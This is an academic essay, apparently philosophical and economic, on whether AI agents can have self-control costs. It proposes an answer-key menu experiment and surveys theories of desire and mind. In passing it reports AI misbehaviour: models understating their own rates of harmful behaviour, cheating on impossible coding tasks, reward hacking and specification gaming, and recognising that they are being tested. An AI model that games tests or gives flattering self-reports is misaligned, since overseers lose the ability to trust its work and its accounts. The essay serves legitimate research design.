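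Models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how they would behave in nine evaluations, which covered things like reward hacking and lying under pressure. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But asking for the same predictions about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the models were apparently drawing on general ideas about AI assistants.

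This part of the test needs only the forecast the agent used to choose its menu, even if that forecast is inaccurate. The larger problem is that the agent may report a more flattering forecast than the one it used. When high rates of a behaviour were harmful, models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. If an agent reports a 3 percent chance of copying but chooses its menu based on an 18 percent chance, lapses would explain 1.08 of the 3 units instead of 0.18. The apparent self-control cost would shrink but not disappear.

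Toussaert asked people what somebody with the same ranking would do. A similar question might suit models, since Blandfort and Pawar found that asking about a generic agent removed most of the understatement. Researchers could also show the agent its record, for example that it had left the key alone in all of 100 earlier runs, and then offer the lock again. If the price falls towards zero, the agent was insuring itself against a lapse. If the price stays near 3, and the agent's new forecast shows that it took the record into account, the price needs another explanation. A model may not take its record into account, however. Given a model's measured behaviour in other conditions, a separate model predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did.

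Asking for the lock could itself make an agent less likely to copy. The agent's statement that it would rather not have the key around stays in its context, and a model tends to continue in line with what it has already written. Researchers should therefore give the full menu to another group of agents without offering them the lock. If those agents copy much more often, asking for the lock explains some of the first group's honest runs.

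### Paying to look honest

A model trained to be honest may choose "Lock away the answer key" only because it sounds like the right thing to do. To control for this, the test can change how useful the key is while keeping the option's wording the same. In some runs, the lock could apply to a key for a different task, which is no use to the agent. In others, the key could be blank half the time, in which case the agent has to solve the task after all. Opening it then has a commitment utility of 7 and a temptation utility of 1.5, halfway between solving and copying. The full menu is worth 8.5, so the most the agent would give up for the lock should fall from 3 to 1.5, whereas an agent that chooses the lock only because it sounds honest has no reason to lower its offer.

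This control comes from an experiment on over-privileged tools. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added a note to each tool about how much access it gave, and agents chose over-privileged tools up to 19.3 percentage points less often. Irrelevant notes in the same format had no such effect. Without that comparison, the drop might have come from adding any text at all.

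An agent may also want the lock because it fears blame, since a user might suspect it of copying if the key is in reach, even if it never opened the file. A log that shows the user whether the agent opened the key would remove this reason, so the price should fall. Under the formula, the price should stay at 3, because the log changes how bad copying would be, which doesn't affect an agent that resists. If the agent mainly fears giving in, the price should rise, as the dieters' bids did when eating carried a $15 loss.

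Some agents will suspect that they are being tested. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model, explaining its answers to a questionnaire about sooner and later payments, wrote that it had recognised a classic experiment on impatience and estimated where people usually switch between the two. A model that has processed the literature on temptation could likewise give the self-control ranking because it is the answer people give.

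To make this less likely, researchers can present the menu choice as routine preparation, such as choosing which folders to make available, without mentioning temptation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that researchers who study whether models exploit loopholes also try to make their environments realistic for this reason. In some runs, researchers can also add cues that suggest a test. If the price rises with the cues, part of it is a response to being evaluated.

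Finally, the lock has to work. Asking an agent whether it would lock a key that doesn't exist would be much easier, but *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) shows that such answers can be badly misleading. GPT-5.6 chose the shortcut in none of 200 written dilemmas, but it cheated in 86 percent of 120 runs when it had to work on coding tasks that were impossible as set. Across five models and three levels of pressure, what models said about shortcuts had no reliable relationship to what they did. An agent that has never faced the key may sincerely say it would lock it and be wrong.

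### Defaults, order and extra reading

Small changes in how options are presented can affect a model's choices more than they affect people's. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, gave 14 models a game that researchers had already run with people. The player sees a table of baskets and prizes with the numbers hidden, can give up a few points to uncover any cell, and then picks a basket. The researchers added nudges, which are changes in how the options appear that leave all of them available.

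In one version, the game offered a default basket that the player could accept or decline. People picked that basket 51 percent of the time when it wasn't the default and 88 percent when it was. GPT-4o, o3 Mini and Claude 3 Haiku accepted the default every time. The default was usually a good choice, but models also followed advice that had no value. When the game suggested a random basket at the start, people took it 35 percent of the time, and eight of the models took it significantly more often.

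Stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were about as sensitive to nudges as people, who are also swayed by them, but this depended on how much the models reasoned. GPT-5 accepted the default 99 percent of the time on its lowest reasoning setting, but less often than people did on medium. Cherep and colleagues estimate that medium effort cost over 100 times as much as the lowest setting in this version of the game. Newer models may resist nudges better, but a menu test that runs an agent on a low setting to save money could end up measuring how the agent responds to the form's layout.

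If the locked folder were the default, a model like GPT-4o might accept it whatever the key contained. Researchers should make the locked folder the default in half of the runs and the open folder in the other half, or set no default and require a choice. They should also list each menu first in half of the runs, because Buchanan and Foster found that position decides many close choices, and the choice is close at the price where the agent is about to switch. Averaging the switching prices from the two orders cancels the position bias if it is equally strong in both.

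Instructions can also determine the choice. *The Troy Moment* (2026) compared two prompts for agents with impossible tasks. Both listed the same seven possible actions, but only one told the agent to stop if the tests were logically flawed. The model Fable mostly stopped at once when given that line, and typically asked a human first when it wasn't. A prompt for the menu test should therefore give no hint of what a good agent would do with the key, and the price should be roughly the same across several wordings.

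The full menu is also longer, and an agent might prefer a folder with less to read. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' decisions get worse as the number of candidates grows, and that early candidates get too much weight, though the difference between one option and two is tiny compared with that. Putting an irrelevant file of the same length into the locked folder makes the two menus equally long. The result could also be biased the other way, because an agent may want the answer key to check its own work. Such an agent would offer less than 3 for the lock, or nothing, even if it found the key tempting, so the task should include another way to check the result.

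### Results that would count for and against

All but the last of the five imaginary agents in the table would give up 3 units to lock the real key.

| Agent | Price, real key | Price, key blank half the time | Price, useless key | Forecast of copying | Actual copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists at a cost | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Copies half the time | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Wrongly expects to copy half the time | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
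| Wants to look honest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Not tempted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Only the results in the top row would support saying that the agent has a self-control cost. They would have to hold up under both menu orders, under several wordings, and when the agent sees a log of its clean record, which should barely change the price. The agent should also value the full menu above the copy-only one, and the price should be far higher than what the agent offers to prevent a 3 percent chance of forced copying. Real results will be noisier than the table, with forecasts of 5 percent or a price of 0.4 for the useless key, so the case would depend on how much of the price is left after subtracting what the other explanations can account for. The internal measurements are needed to tell whether anything in the agent's activations plays the part of that cost.

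The bottom row would refute the ascription for this temptation if the agent showed that it understood the offers. It would have to give up about 60 steps to avoid the copy-only menu, but none to lock a key that it correctly expected not to use. An agent might still foresee that it will resist without foreseeing the strain of resisting. To check for this, researchers can repeat the offer partway through the task, after several failed attempts at an honest solution with the key still in reach. If the agent still won't give up a single step to have the key removed, it has no self-control cost in Gul and Pesendorfer's sense.

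## Literal and as-if readings of these ascriptions

Suppose a coding agent produced the results in the top row of that table. It gave up 30 steps to lock the answer key, forecast that it would never copy, and never copied. Two people could accept these results and still disagree about whether the agent has a self-control cost, because one takes the phrase literally and the other only as shorthand for the pattern in the numbers. Economists have had this dispute about people, and philosophers have had a similar one about beliefs and desires in general.

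### Preferences as choices, or as states of mind

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) defends revealed preference, an approach in which economic models describe choices and make no claims about minds or brains. Saying that a dieter prefers salad to fish then means only that she would choose salad over fish. Under this approach, u and v are numbers that reproduce a ranking of menus, and a self-control cost is a difference between two of these numbers. If the formula fits the rankings of a dieter, a pigeon or a program, that system has a self-control cost by definition.

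One of their arguments concerns drug addicts. Even if addicts' purchases are consistent enough for an economist to describe them as maximising a utility function, this doesn't show that their brains have no separate functions. The Bet On It blog post *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* criticises the two economists for setting aside psychologists' findings on the same questions, but considers this argument stronger. By the same reasoning, describing someone's choices with two utility functions doesn't show that she has two inner systems. So fitting u and v to an AI agent's choices would not establish that its activations contain either.

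Opponents of revealed preference, often called mentalists, think that preferences are states of mind that explain choices. They point to linguistics, where researchers gave up on describing children as learners who only respond to stimuli. Children's grammatical mistakes don't look like random trial and error, and children hardly ever make certain possible mistakes. An inner capacity for language explains this pattern, and mentalists think economists should accept inner states on the same grounds. Mentalists need not reduce these states to the firing of neurons, and some agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't try.

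Choices can hide the way an agent decides. In an example from this debate, a manager receives two job applications in alphabetical order and always takes the one on top without opening either. Somebody who saw only her choices might conclude that she prefers the first candidate. The language models that chose whichever investment portfolio came first are in much the same position as the manager. Defenders of revealed preference can reply that the observer should reverse the pile and watch again. This is a good reply, but the observer will think of reversing the pile only if she has some idea how the manager decides.

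Dekel and Lipman showed that every ranking the formula can produce also fits somebody who lapses at random, which causes trouble for both sides. If menu rankings are the only evidence, an economist relying on revealed preference has two formulas for the same ranking and no reason except convenience to choose between them. "She pays a cost to resist" and "she gives in half the time" would then mean the same thing, even though only one of the two people ever eats the fish. The definition therefore has to cover the choices people make from the menus as well. The program with 1,000 learners then no longer qualifies, because it usually takes the small reward when it has the choice.

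Mentalists can cite the result as a case of two different states of mind producing the same ranking, but further choices may never settle which state a system is in. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, imagine a language model that is only a huge table of stored answers. Suppose such a table contained a reply to every possible offer about the answer key, copied from an agent that really struggled with temptation. Its choices would match that agent's at both stages, but it would not be tempted by the key. It would still have a self-control cost under the revealed-preference definition. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this, because they use "self-control cost" only to describe choices, but anyone who finds it absurd must mean something more by the phrase.

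To measure commitment utility, an economist needs choices that temptation does not affect, and there may not be any. *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference* makes this objection to Gul and Pesendorfer and adds that temptation can remove the wish for commitment. For example, a dieter who can already smell the burgers while choosing a restaurant may pick the one that sells them. The paper proposes starting from preference reversals instead, like those of the pigeons. An AI agent may be a better subject than the dieter, since researchers control everything in its context and can make the offer before it starts a difficult task. But the offer has to mention the key, and that might be enough to tempt some agents.

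*How mindless is standard economics really?* makes the more general criticism that standard economics has content that no choice procedure could reveal, so economists already use other evidence. Toussaert did so when she asked people, without payment, how likely they were to read the secret story. Rejecting such answers on principle would be odd, because they helped to show that her subjects weren't paying out of fear of giving in. The reason for caution with AI agents is practical, because their self-reports are much less reliable.

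### Good predictions as the whole test

Interpretationists take a position between these two. They agree with the mentalists that beliefs and desires explain behaviour, but they hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Daniel Dennett's version is the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Dennett holds that if this works well enough, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, literal and as-if readings no longer differ, because a description that is useful enough is also true.

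Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this to language models and stress how little it requires. The system need not be conscious or intelligent, or have a particular internal state for each belief. They compare it with the view that a language model is more like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people wrote and has no beliefs or desires. One objection to the library view is that models write new sentences, but they argue that these can inherit their meaning from the training text. They think the view has more trouble explaining how a model can refer to a new thing by a newly invented name, because nothing in the training text uses the name for that thing. Beliefs, desires and intentions would explain this.

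A variation on their example could test whether an agent's menu preference only reproduces what people have written about temptation. Researchers could give an agent a tool with a meaningless name and let it learn through use that the tool offers a tempting shortcut. If the agent then gave up steps to have the tool removed, its choice could not come from text about that tool, although it could still be following the general idea that people avoid temptations.

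Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing AI systems have desires according to interpretationism. Their example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents, programs that combine a language model with written records of goals, plans and observations. One resident had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met all the other residents, invited them, and asked what activities they would like. It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without citing that goal.

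The usual objection is that the test is too easy, since a thermometer's behaviour also fits the hypothesis that it wants to show the right temperature. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain Dennett's reply, which is that the hypothesis has to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. By this fairly demanding standard, a self-control cost has to predict something that a simpler description doesn't. For the program with 1,000 learners, the discount factors and rewards predict everything, and for the pigeons, hyperbolic discounting does nearly as well. For Toussaert's subjects, a self-control cost explains the pattern of payments, but random indulgence doesn't.

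### Is a language model's behaviour stable enough to interpret?

We can interpret an agent only if it is somewhat consistent. Smith and colleagues accept the intentional stance as a practical method, but point out that it works best when we already know two of three things: what an agent believes, wants and does. We can guess an animal's drives, so its actions tell us something about its beliefs. With a language model, we are often unsure of both beliefs and goals. Its apparent beliefs change easily with the context, and it tends to treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. In plain conversation, it also takes no actions that could contradict its words, so Smith and colleagues suggest that agents with tools may be better subjects. In the answer-key test, researchers would address these difficulties by giving the agent a real task and recording its forecast.

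Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how consistent a model's answers are. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce a higher result. For each case, they asked a model for 16 answers. Some were probabilities and others were decisions, and some of the decisions came with a bet, a threshold or a statement of how bad each mistake would be.

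These questions should fit together. If missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one, it is worth testing when 2 × p is greater than 1 − p, which means when the probability p of disease is above one third. A bet at 2:1 odds is worth taking above the same point. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a decision, they assumed

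logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and a and b belong to the question. If b is large, the model says yes nearly always when z is above a certain threshold and nearly never when it is below. The researchers inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. The most capable models also had far fewer contradictions such as calling an event 60 percent likely but turning down a favourable bet on it. Their behaviour remained predictable when the researchers fitted the formula to two kinds of question, or to two of the three subject areas, and tested it on the remaining one.

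This is good evidence that the objection from instability is weaker for capable models than it used to be. But it covers beliefs about patients, players and experiments, and many of the questions specified the model's payoffs. It doesn't show that a model's own preferences are as consistent, and Buchanan and Foster's results suggest that at least the strength of those preferences may not be.

Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second hidden number to their model, but kept the simpler version because the addition didn't detectably improve the predictions. An interpretationist could test for self-control costs in the same way, accepting the temptation utility v as a second number only if it predicts offers left out of the fitting. For the agent with the answer key, v should pass this test. If the key works with probability p, opening it has a commitment utility of 10 − 6p and a temptation utility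 of 3p, so the formula predicts that the agent will give up 3p units to lock it. After one offer of 30 steps for a key that always works, an observer could predict 6 steps for a key that works one time in five, and 24 for a key that works four times in five. With u alone, the prediction would be zero every time. Random indulgence predicts the same 6 and 24 steps if the agent copies from a working key half the time, so the observer would still need to watch what the agent does with the key.

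### Quasi-desires

David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that language models are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if it can be interpreted, from its behaviour, as having the desire, whether or not it really does. This definition keeps the interpretationists' test but drops their claim that passing it is enough for having the desire, a claim Chalmers says most philosophers reject. By the same method, an agent could have a quasi-self-control cost, which is what the as-if reading ascribes.

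Chalmers concedes that even simple systems have quasi-desires, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-desires to cross the flat. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds quasi-desires unsatisfying for this reason. ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, would quasi-desire to learn about the person typing, so the concept would not help explain how ELIZA differs from a modern language model. Congdon also objects that telling a model to play a villain instantly inverts its quasi-desires, so they may be closer to predictions about the present context than to a psychological state.

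The reply to the second objection is that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour and need not extend beyond it. The persona results from Gilg and colleagues also make the inversion look less arbitrary, because the cruel character had its own pattern of preferences.

The objection that these ascriptions are too easy to make seems right, but whether it matters depends on their purpose. A developer deciding whether to leave the answer key in an agent's folder needs to predict what the agent will do, and a quasi-cost is enough for that. Someone asking whether locking the key away would be kind to the agent needs to know more, because an agent can have a quasi-cost even if nothing is better or worse for it.

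### What would have to be inside

Representationalists about the mind hold that a belief or desire is an internal state that stands for something and plays the right part in producing behaviour, so predictable behaviour alone is not enough. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from different theories of what makes a state a representation and argue that states in language models meet them all. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board. Researchers could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

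Their conditions also show what it would take for a pattern of activations to represent temptation utility:

- It carries information about how strongly each option pulls, so that a probe could read v from it.
- It has effects. Strengthening it changes what the model would give up for the restricted menu.
- The model reasons with it in ways people would recognise, for example by planning around an option that it expects to find hard to resist.
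- Its structure matches that of temptation. An answer key that is blank half the time should come out halfway between the real key and a useless one.
- Training produced it because it carried this information.

Gemma's preference vector comes close to meeting the first two conditions, though only for the sum of u and v. Goldstein and Levinstein also think that beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act as well as representations. They find the evidence for these dispositions suggestive, especially from games, but inconclusive. The agent's forecast of its own copying is supposed to be a belief, so it should meet conditions too. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* repeats two conditions from earlier work, that beliefs should mostly be true and that they should fit together. The runs in which researchers override the agent's request would test the first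 condition, and showing the agent its own record would test the second.

The main objection is that a system may do something regularly without any internal state that represents it. Smith and colleagues mention a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding it, though nothing in the program represents that kind of attack. An agent might likewise resist temptations and avoid menus that contain them through many separate habits, with no single quantity that corresponds to v. A strict representationalist would have to deny that this agent has a self-control cost, however well the formula predicted its choices. She would also have to suspend judgement about Toussaert's subjects, because nobody looked for u and v in their brains. Most people would find this too strict and accept the human case by analogy with themselves. The analogy is much weaker for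 a language model, so internal evidence matters more there.

*Desire homuncularism* draws on Dennett's later work to propose a different internal requirement, that a genuine mind's goals are made up of what its parts care about. A corporation that replaces an employee still aims at profit, whereas a volunteer club's goals shift when members come and go. The dieter, pulled between health and burgers, is more like the club. But so is the program with 1,000 learners, because making one learner more patient can change whether the whole program commits. It would be strange to say that the learners care about anything, so having goals that shift with its parts can't be enough to make something a mind.

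### Agency, learning and drives

According to Butlin's abstracts on the philosophy website PhilPeople, it isn't obvious that language agents are agents, because they choose what to do by querying a language model. In one paper he argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples of correct outputs, are not. Both learn to produce outputs in response to inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of what the system does.

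Developers train language models on human text and with rewards, so a model in a menu test might lock away the answer key for either of two reasons. It might be imitating the many people in its training text who lock temptations away, or it might have received low rewards in earlier tasks when it had open access to answers. Only the second reason would reflect the value that locking the key had for the model's own results. The pigeons and the program with 1,000 learners easily pass this test because both learned from rewards, but neither showed a self-control cost. Qualifying as an agent with a menu preference therefore doesn't establish that a system has a self-control cost.

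One objection to making agency depend so heavily on training is that two models could have identical weights even if one was trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement. They would behave the same way in every situation, for the same internal reasons, yet only one would count as an agent. Someone who wants to know whether a system has a self-control cost may reasonably care more about how it works now than how it was trained.

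Butlin also argues that basic drives, such as hunger, are not desires. The formula doesn't make this distinction, because v measures any pull. If the dieter's craving is a drive, a language model might have desires and still lack anything like v, since it has no body to keep fed. But training could give it strong tendencies that work like drives, and the pull toward the memorised answer in the 24 and 48 episode may be one.

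### The sceptics and the signing apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns against describing AI systems in mental terms. It compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that humans don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between trainers and another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange. He had probably learned that making many signs quickly got him a treat sooner.

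Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in work on scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, and no clear account of what would count as evidence. Some of the cases here are open to the same criticism. Opus 4's ban on visiting more rooms, Opus 4.6's talk of a demon and Opus 5's wish for checks on its work are all "water bird" stories, single episodes or informal reports in which a model produced the words that a tempted person might use.

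Summerfield and colleagues' paper criticises methods and doesn't show that AI systems lack goals. They say explicitly that they aren't dismissing scheming or its risks. Research on menus also has a theory, which ape research lacked, that predicts in advance what choices to expect from random indulgence, flexibility and plain preference. The useless key and the blank key in the answer-key test are the controls the sceptics ask for. If an agent passed with those controls in place, a sceptic would need a specific rival explanation, as Terrace had for Nim.

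### Whose preference would it be?

The dieter who picks the restaurant is the same person who will sit in front of the burger. If they were different people, giving something up for a restricted menu would mean something different. A parent who pays to keep sweets out of the house may be sparing her child a struggle, but she bears no self-control cost herself. A language model runs in many conversations at once, so it isn't obvious that the system choosing from the menu is the same chooser that picked the menu.

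Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates. One is the model, meaning the trained network. Chalmers rejects it partly because the same network behaves very differently in different conversations. He also rejects the hardware, since one conversation may move between data centres and one chip serves many users. The remaining candidates are the virtual instance, which is the network as it runs in a single conversation, and the thread, which continues even if the conversation passes to another network. Chalmers prefers the thread. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance among these, but add two candidates of their own, a persona within a single conversation and a persona wherever the same network takes it on.

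The choice of candidate determines which experiments have one chooser at both stages.

| Who the chooser is | Both stages in one conversation | Stages in separate conversations | One conversation that switches networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Same | Same | Different |
| The virtual instance | Same | Different | Different |
| The thread | Same | Different | Same |
| The persona in one conversation | Same, if the persona lasts | Different | Different |
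| The persona across conversations | Same, if the persona lasts | Same, if the persona recurs | Different |

Keeping both stages in one conversation, with one network and one persona, satisfies every candidate in the table, though it wouldn't satisfy the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Beckmann and Butlin report that he thinks the only possible conscious subjects here are the hardware and the single pass of computation that produces each word. Birch argues that only the transcript and the shared weights join one pass to the next. On a view like this, no chooser would last from the menu to the choice, so the model could have no menu preference in the ordinary sense.

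Beckmann and Butlin reply that the passes share much more than the transcript, because each new word draws on stored results from processing all the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, they count 64,000 separate channels of this kind feeding into the prediction that follows the first 100 words or word pieces. Some of what these channels carry resembles an intention. When Claude had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line, and the stored results kept steering it towards that ending. An agent's reason for locking the key could persist in the same way. Another network taking over the conversation would have only the transcript and might form a different plan.

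A persona can also change partway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. Asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then left the text unchanged but shifted the results the model had stored from processing its own earlier words towards the ordinary assistant persona, and it called itself a language model all ten times. They consider these experiments preliminary. For a menu test, this means the chooser can change even if the transcript stays the same, so researchers should check the persona at both stages.

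*This Is So Claude!* (2026) argues that finding an internal direction that controls a trait doesn't establish the boundaries of a single AI mind. For example, researchers can use a direction for sycophancy to make a network more or less sycophantic without learning whether the network contains one subject or many.

Some economic claims about menu preferences don't require a single mind. In Strotz's model, the planner restricts her later self much as she might restrict somebody else. Separate runs of an AI model could fit this pattern. If one run gave something up to keep an option from a later run, it would have a preference over that run's menus. Attributing a self-control cost requires more, because the earlier run must count the later run's strain as its own. Otherwise, giving something up shows only concern for another run, which is plausible given that Mythos 5 was more willing to choose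 an exit for another copy than for itself.

Researchers can copy a software agent partway through a run, which Toussaert couldn't do with people. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, copied the run, and questioned the copies separately, showing that a model's beliefs change as it deliberates. In a menu test, researchers could copy the run just after the agent asks for the lock and observe 100 copies with the key in reach. All the copies would share the same menu choice and forecast. Whether they count as one chooser or 100 is a hard question, but either way each copy would have started from that request.

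### Must the cost be felt?

In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, the cost of self-control is a number, and the evidence for it is that the chooser will give something up to avoid it. The chooser need not feel the cost. A phone that blocks notifications uses some battery power to do so, but this is not a cost in their sense, because the phone does nothing to avoid it.

Most philosophical theories of desire don't require feeling either. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the standard theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They find it conceivable that someone could act from moral duty without any pleasure, and that we could know aliens had desires without knowing whether they were conscious. The main exception is the hedonic theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming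 to be so. If the hedonic theory is right and AI systems cannot have experiences, they have no desires, and so no self-control costs that depend on desires. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes experience among the dispositions that make up a belief, so on his view a system with all the other dispositions would be a borderline case of a believer.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that ordinary practice gives us some reason to credit language models with metaphysically undemanding states, such as beliefs and desires, but that we should be more cautious about crediting them with conscious experience. A menu preference is an undemanding state. A self-control cost is also undemanding if the term means a quantity that affects choices, but it calls for more caution if the term means the strain that a dieter feels.

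In people, the self-control cost in the formula probably goes together with a struggle. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, argues that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all human decisions, and that affective desires differ from goals. A dieter's commitment utility u might then reflect her goal, and her temptation utility v an affective desire. A language model could have something like goals without affective desires, so its conflicts would be between goals. If the formula still fitted its choices, the cost term would measure a kind of conflict that would not be a struggle in a person.

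Feeling matters most for questions about welfare. Butlin defines sentience as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, and considers it arguably sufficient, and possibly necessary, for a being to matter morally. Some philosophers instead tie welfare to satisfied desires, which need not involve experience. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* points out that many of them exclude compulsions and count only "genuine" desires, and that genuine desires may turn out to require experience even if other desires don't. Temptation is an awkward case for these philosophers. If the pull of the answer key is a compulsion, frustrating it does the agent no harm, although the formula subtracts the frustrated pull from the value of the menu. The wish to have the key locked might be a genuine desire, and satisfying it might benefit the agent.

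The theory doesn't require a self-control cost to be felt, and an AI system can have one in the undemanding sense without feeling it. But the cost may have to be felt for resisting temptation to be bad for the system.

### The cases under each account

The table shows whether each system has a self-control cost according to five accounts. Revealed preference here covers choices at both stages, and the interpretationist's answers also hold for Chalmers's quasi-costs. The last two rows describe imaginary systems, the agent that produced the top row of results in the answer-key test and a table of stored answers that reproduces all of that agent's choices.

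| Case | Revealed preference | Mentalist | Interpretationist | Representationalist | Cost must be felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toussaert's self-control types | Yes: they paid for the restricted menu and nearly all resisted | Probably: payments followed interest, not fear of lapsing | Yes: the cost predicts the payments | Open: nobody looked inside | Probably: people can feel strain, though she didn't measure it |
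| Pigeons that commit | No: they take the small reward | No evidence: discounting explains the choices | No: discounting predicts as well | Open: nobody looked inside | Unknown: nobody measured strain |
| Program with 1,000 learners | No: it usually takes the small reward | No: the code computes no such cost | No: the code predicts everything | No: the program stores no second value | No: nothing suggests feeling |
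| Opus 4.6 writing 48 | No verdict: it never chose a menu | Not shown: a memorised answer explains it | No: a habit predicts as well | Not shown: there is a pull, but no cost of resisting it | Unknown: similar signals occur without the pull |
| Models that choose an exit | No: they want more options | No evidence: disliking a conversation explains it | No: flexibility predicts it | Not shown: nobody looked for a cost | Unknown: any distress may come from the conversation |
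| Gemma choosing tasks | No verdict: the choices give only u + v | Not shown: appeal explains the choices | No: one utility is enough | Not shown: the theory needs two values | Unknown: nobody tested for strain |
| Agent that passes the answer-key test | Yes: by definition | Probably: the controls exclude the main rivals | Yes: if the results hold across wordings | Open: depends on its activations | Unknown: choices can't show it |
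| Stored answers that match that agent | Yes: the choices are the same | No: nothing pulls towards the key | Disputed: the cost is a far shorter description than the list | No: the list contains no values | No: nothing suggests feeling |

None of the accounts supports attributing a self-control cost to any AI system tested so far, in most cases because nobody has run the right experiment. The philosophical disagreement would start to matter if an agent passed the answer-key test. Someone who attributed the cost to that agent but not to the stored answers would have to rely on how the agent arrives at its choices, and could no longer say that u and v only summarise those choices.
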